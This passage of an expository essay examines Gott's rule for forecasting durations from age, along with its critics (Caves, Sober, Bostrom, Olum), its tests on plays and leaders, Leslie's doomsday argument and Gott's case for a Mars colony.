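Their other two replies defend a weaker claim, that an older thing can often be expected to last longer, even if not by as much as Gott's rule implies. Caves and Olum assume that things begin at random dates and that we are equally likely to meet them at any stage of life. If either assumption fails, the two factors of $T$ may not cancel, and the age may then carry information of its own. This is correct, but Caves's argument is compatible with the weaker claim. In the middle row of the table, an old journal has better prospects than a young one, and Caves obtained that result just by removing the shorter durations from an ordinary prior. Other priors reverse the effect. As Monton and Kierland themselves point out, older adults can usually expect fewer remaining years than younger ones.

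### The same dispute in 2026

A recent version of the dispute concerns the number of people who will ever live. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026; Jesse Goodman, not Steven) use a likelihood of $1/N$ for a total of $N$ humans, if $N$ is at least the observer's birth rank, with no compensating factor of $N$. In their framework, someone with exactly your memories and circumstances must exist, and you must then be that person out of all $N$. Your birth rank is one of those circumstances, so a larger $N$ gives that person no extra chances to exist, but makes you less likely to be that person.

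Brewer and colleagues contrast this with the approach of the statistician Radford Neal, who uses only the first of these two conditions. Neal's likelihood is zero for totals smaller than the observer's birth rank and the same for all other totals, which matches Caves's result for durations. With a prior of $1/N$, Brewer and colleagues' likelihood leads to Gott's rule, with births in place of time. Neal's likelihood with the same prior gives no proper posterior, just as a prior of $1/T$ gives none in Caves's calculation.

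## Tests of the rule and its use for human extinction

Gott tested his rule on plays and politicians. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, he found 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway, and he phoned the theatres to ask how long each had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the rule's 95 percent interval, and the other four had outlasted their lower limits. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, which had been open for 24 days, ran for another 765, fairly close to its upper limit of 936 more days.

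Gott also followed the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the rule was right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, a success rate of 94.55 percent, with one case still open. Some of these forecasts were easy to get right. Queen Elizabeth II had reigned for 41 years, so her upper limit was another 1,611 years, and the forecast could fail only if she left the throne within 386 days. But the intervals were not too wide for the group as a whole, since 95 percent intervals should miss about 16 of 312 leaders and Gott's missed 17.

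### Coverage and single cases

These results measure *coverage*, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. Gott included every play running and every leader in power on a date chosen without regard to them, so about 95 percent of them should have been in the middle 95 percent of their runs. Caves agreed that the rule works for such a sample, but denied that this gives the odds for a single thing whose age you know.

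Suppose every dog lives for exactly 12 years, and you meet dogs of all ages. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. That is right for the group, because half the dogs are under six and will live that long. But it is wrong for any dog whose age you know, since a four-year-old is certain to reach eight and an eight-year-old will die before 16.

Gott calculated that the 95 percent interval would be right for 96 percent of everyone alive in 1993, but more often for the middle-aged than for the very young or very old. People can therefore use their age to help judge whether to trust the interval. For example, the rule gives a 90-year-old a 97.5 percent chance of living at least another 2.3 years, which is clearly too high.

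In 1999 Caves asked the members of his physics department about their dogs and filed a notarized list of 24 of them. Six were over ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at 2:1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not reach twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, so Gott could expect to win $3,000, with only a 7 in 64 chance of losing money.

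Gott declined, and Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying, "I don't do bets." He also said the bet was biased, because his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died, so he would have won every bet.

Gott's reply is a fair defence of the rule's coverage. He expected the interval to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs, since only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits. But Caves had chosen the six dogs by age alone, and age is the only information the rule uses. If knowing that a dog is old makes the rule unsuitable, then knowing that the Berlin Wall was eight years old might too. Gott's forecasts for the Wall, *Nature* and the human species each start from the known age of a single thing.

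Testing such forecasts requires sorting the cases by age. Olum did this for Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. Total runs of 50 to 100 days were the most common. Beyond that peak, excluding a few very long runs, the density of total durations fell roughly as $1/T^{1.7}$, close to the $1/T^2$ required for Gott's rule to hold. On Olum's curve, a show past the peak has about a 62 percent chance of doubling its age, compared with 50 percent under the rule. The rule is less accurate for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156 days, but the chance based on the records is 78 percent. Few of Gott's 44 shows were that new, so this error had little chance to appear in his sample.

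### Old regimes and old species

Sober thought Gott's tests were too easy to pass. Checking one wide interval, Sober wrote, is like testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The random-moment assumption also implies, for example, that plays should be as likely to be in the first twentieth of their run as in any other twentieth. A referee counted the 38 of Gott's plays that had closed by 2002 and found between zero and four in each twentieth, with no clear trend. Sober acknowledged that the plays therefore pass this finer test.

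Sober doubted that the rule would hold for political regimes. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, and for anything of that age the rule gives a 1 in 40 chance of ending within 1.3 years and a 1 in 40 chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years. Sober was willing to bet that far fewer than 1 in 40 repressive regimes last that long. He gave no counts, but a regime that lasted 2,000 years and ended today would have begun under the Roman emperor Tiberius. He raised the same doubt about barriers like the Berlin Wall, since the rule implies that 1 in 40 barriers that are eight years old will stand for more than another 312 years.

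Sober had some data to draw on for species. Under Gott's rule, a species that is 2 million years old should face a tenth of the yearly extinction risk of one that is 200,000 years old. But in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen studied genera and families and found that, within a given group, older lineages were as likely to die out as younger ones. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes the method of plotting the share of lineages that survive to each age on a logarithmic scale. A constant risk gives a straight line, while Gott's rule would give a curve that flattens with age.

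Sober conceded that genera and families are not species, and later evidence on age and extinction risk is mixed. According to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, age made no difference to the extinction risk of insect groups in stable periods, but older groups were more at risk during a mass extinction about 252 million years ago. Studies of plankton and carnivores found that younger groups were more at risk. *Origins of Biodiversity* mentions evidence that risk falls with age in most genera, but treats the question as open. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, also considers it unclear whether young species generally die out faster. Some of this evidence tends to support Gott's rule. But the rule requires risk to be exactly inversely proportional to age, and whether risk rises or falls with age seems to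 depend on the group and the period.

### What we know about human survival

Bostrom objected that we know too much about our situation to use a rule meant for people who know nothing. In *The Doomsday Argument*, he asks you to imagine that you belong to a terrorist group that will blow up Stonehenge tonight. You would not forecast the monument's future from its age of nearly 4,000 years. Gott could restrict his rule to cases where we have no other relevant information, but then it would not apply to humanity, because we know about nuclear weapons, asteroids and the fate of other species.

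Olum adds that many of these dangers have little to do with how many millennia people lived before they learned how to destroy themselves. He thinks a sensible forecast has two peaks, because we may well die out fairly soon, but if we survive this period and settle the Galaxy, we could last a very long time.

Gott answered that any prior built from our own circumstances would be speculation, and different people would speculate differently. Anyone can use the vague prior, which makes it suitable for public policy, but it leaves out relevant evidence. People who disagree about the risk of nuclear war can still agree that nuclear weapons matter, yet the rule takes almost no account of them. It gives about a 0.05 percent chance of extinction within a century, and it would have given almost the same figure in 1900, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon.

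### Leslie's doomsday argument

John Leslie's doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had thought of earlier but not published, starts from such evidence. You first estimate how many humans there will ever be, ignoring your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. Then you treat yourself as a random draw from all those humans and use your birth rank to update the estimate.

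Bostrom gives an example in *The Doomsday Argument*. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and the evidence about wars, asteroids and so on gives the smaller total a probability of 5 percent. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. The chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large, so the rank multiplies the odds on the small total by 1,000:

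$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1{,}000 = \frac{50}{0.95} \approx 53.$$

Odds of 53 to 1 equal a probability of about 98 percent. At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in roughly 1,100 years.

The result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of one in a million for the small total would rise to only about one in a thousand. Leslie stressed that his argument only raises your initial estimate of the risk, and that we can lower the risk again, for instance through nuclear disarmament.

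Leslie therefore meets Buch's demand for a prior, although that prior can be hard to choose. It has to leave out your birth rank, but most estimates of the risk of nuclear war or an asteroid strike start from the present day. Someone who arrives at a prior of 5 percent this way may already have used the fact that about 60 billion people have been born.

Goodman's question remains, now as the question of which reference class to choose. Leslie thought you could choose the class to suit your question, as long as you adjusted the prior to match. Bostrom answered with the example of the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose this class will last exactly as long as humanity, and you think there is a 25 percent chance that both will end by 2100.

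To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that if humans go extinct by 2100, 75 billion will ever have lived, 5 billion of whom learn about DNA. If humans survive past 2100, the figures are 200 billion and 100 billion. The probability of extinction by 2100 then rises from 25 to 47 percent if you count all humans, and from 25 to 87 percent if you count only those who learn about DNA. The event and its prior are the same in both calculations, so adjusting the prior cannot remove the conflict.

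Sober rejected the assumption of a random draw. He argued that an urn model suits cases where a chance process is at work, but no such process assigned you a place in human history. He also proposed a test of Leslie's reasoning by analogy. Sober had joined a coin collectors' association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. If Leslie's reasoning held for organizations of equal age, the ones Sober joined earlier should tend to die out sooner, and he saw no reason to expect that.

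In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that the argument does not need a physical lottery. The random draw expresses how confident you should be about your place in history, given a certain total. Sober's analogy is also loose. He joined all his organizations within a few decades, so his joining dates are weak evidence of how such dates would be spread over an organization's whole life.

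### More people, more chances to exist

Olum accepts Leslie's update on birth rank but thinks Leslie has left out an earlier one. If 200 trillion people will live, you have 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them as you would if 200 billion will live. Your existence should therefore move the odds on the small total from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Updating on your birth rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 1:19, or a 5 percent chance. Bostrom calls the extra step the *self-indication assumption*.

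The cancellation works like the factor of $T$ that Gott left out for durations. But Gott could have gone to Berlin and found no wall, whereas nobody can discover that they do not exist. Olum admits that the case is less clear for people than for walls, and argues for the extra step with a thought experiment.

An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If she chose everyone at random from a large pool, being chosen made tails 100 times as likely as heads, and your room number brings the odds back to even. If she had promised you a place however the coin landed, being chosen gave you no evidence about the toss, and your room number makes heads 99 percent probable.

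Leslie treats existence like the promised place. Olum objects that the experimenter could have promised places to at most ten people, because heads leaves room for only ten. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 people have no promise and cannot reason as you do. In the real world, nobody seems to have had a guaranteed place.

Olum also borrows a case from Bostrom. A nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. Humanity firmly resolves to colonize space if the star explodes and to stay on Earth otherwise. An explosion would put us among the first tiny fraction of all humans, so by doomsday reasoning the star is unlikely to explode. It is even unlikely to have exploded already without our having seen it yet. Olum takes this as a sign that the reasoning is wrong, while Bostrom argued that the consequence is less strange than it looks.

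Bostrom's main case against the self-indication assumption involves a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable. But he suggests that theories of very large universes might deserve lower priors, much as you would trust a stranger less if he promised you ten million dollars tomorrow for one dollar today.

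Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply with two theories on which the universe is the same size, so a penalty for size makes no difference, but one theory has observers a trillion times denser than the other. The philosopher bets on the theory with more observers and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. Because the experiment had a one in a million chance of misleading, he still gives the other theory only one chance in a million, and he bets against it again.

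Leslie's resistance rests on a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, on which planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the Galaxy. Finding that the Sun lies at that distance should strongly support the theory. But suppose the theory was initially as probable as one on which planets are everywhere. Olum's weighting would first make Marochnik's theory very improbable, because it implies fewer observers, and the discovery would only make the two theories equally probable again. Olum grants that this is "quite counterintuitive" and accepts it.

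Each side so has to accept something hard to believe. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both the self-indication assumption and the doomsday conclusion because they think the evidence does not settle which reference class to use. In Bostrom's example, the difference between 5 and 98 percent comes from a disagreement about how to reason from one's own existence, so better estimates of the risk of war or asteroids would not resolve it.

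### Gott's advice on space

Gott wanted people to act on his forecasts. In 2006 human spaceflight was 45 years old, so his rule gave it an even chance of ending within another 45 years. The same rule gave the human species an even chance of lasting at least another 200,000 years. Gott worried that human spaceflight would end before we had settled anywhere else, leaving us stranded on Earth until we went extinct. He therefore proposed founding a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years.

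He thought this was feasible. He estimated that sending eight colonists would mean delivering 501 tons to the surface of Mars, including their transport. In the previous 45 years, NASA had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit, and the same launch capacity could have delivered about 2,146 tons to Mars.

Gott also used his rule to estimate that humans have an even chance of settling at least one more planet, because everyone so far was born on the first planet to have humans. This again raises Goodman's question of what to count, since Gott had counted people instead of planets in his forecast for colonizing the whole Galaxy. And everyone who lives before the first colony is born on the first planet, whether or not a colony follows.

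Most of the case for a colony does not depend on the rule. Gott compared colonies to life insurance, since a disaster on Earth might spare people on Mars. He thought one colony might as much as double our long-term survival prospects. If each planet had its own constant and independent risk of disaster, a second home would make the average time until both were empty 50% longer, and longer still if survivors on one could resettle the other. The benefit would be smaller for dangers that could reach both planets.

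Gott's reason for hurrying does not depend on the rule either. He pointed out that governments abandon expensive projects, as Egypt did with pyramids and China with long voyages of exploration. Only the 45-year deadline comes from the rule, and space budgets and launch plans would be a better guide to how long we have.
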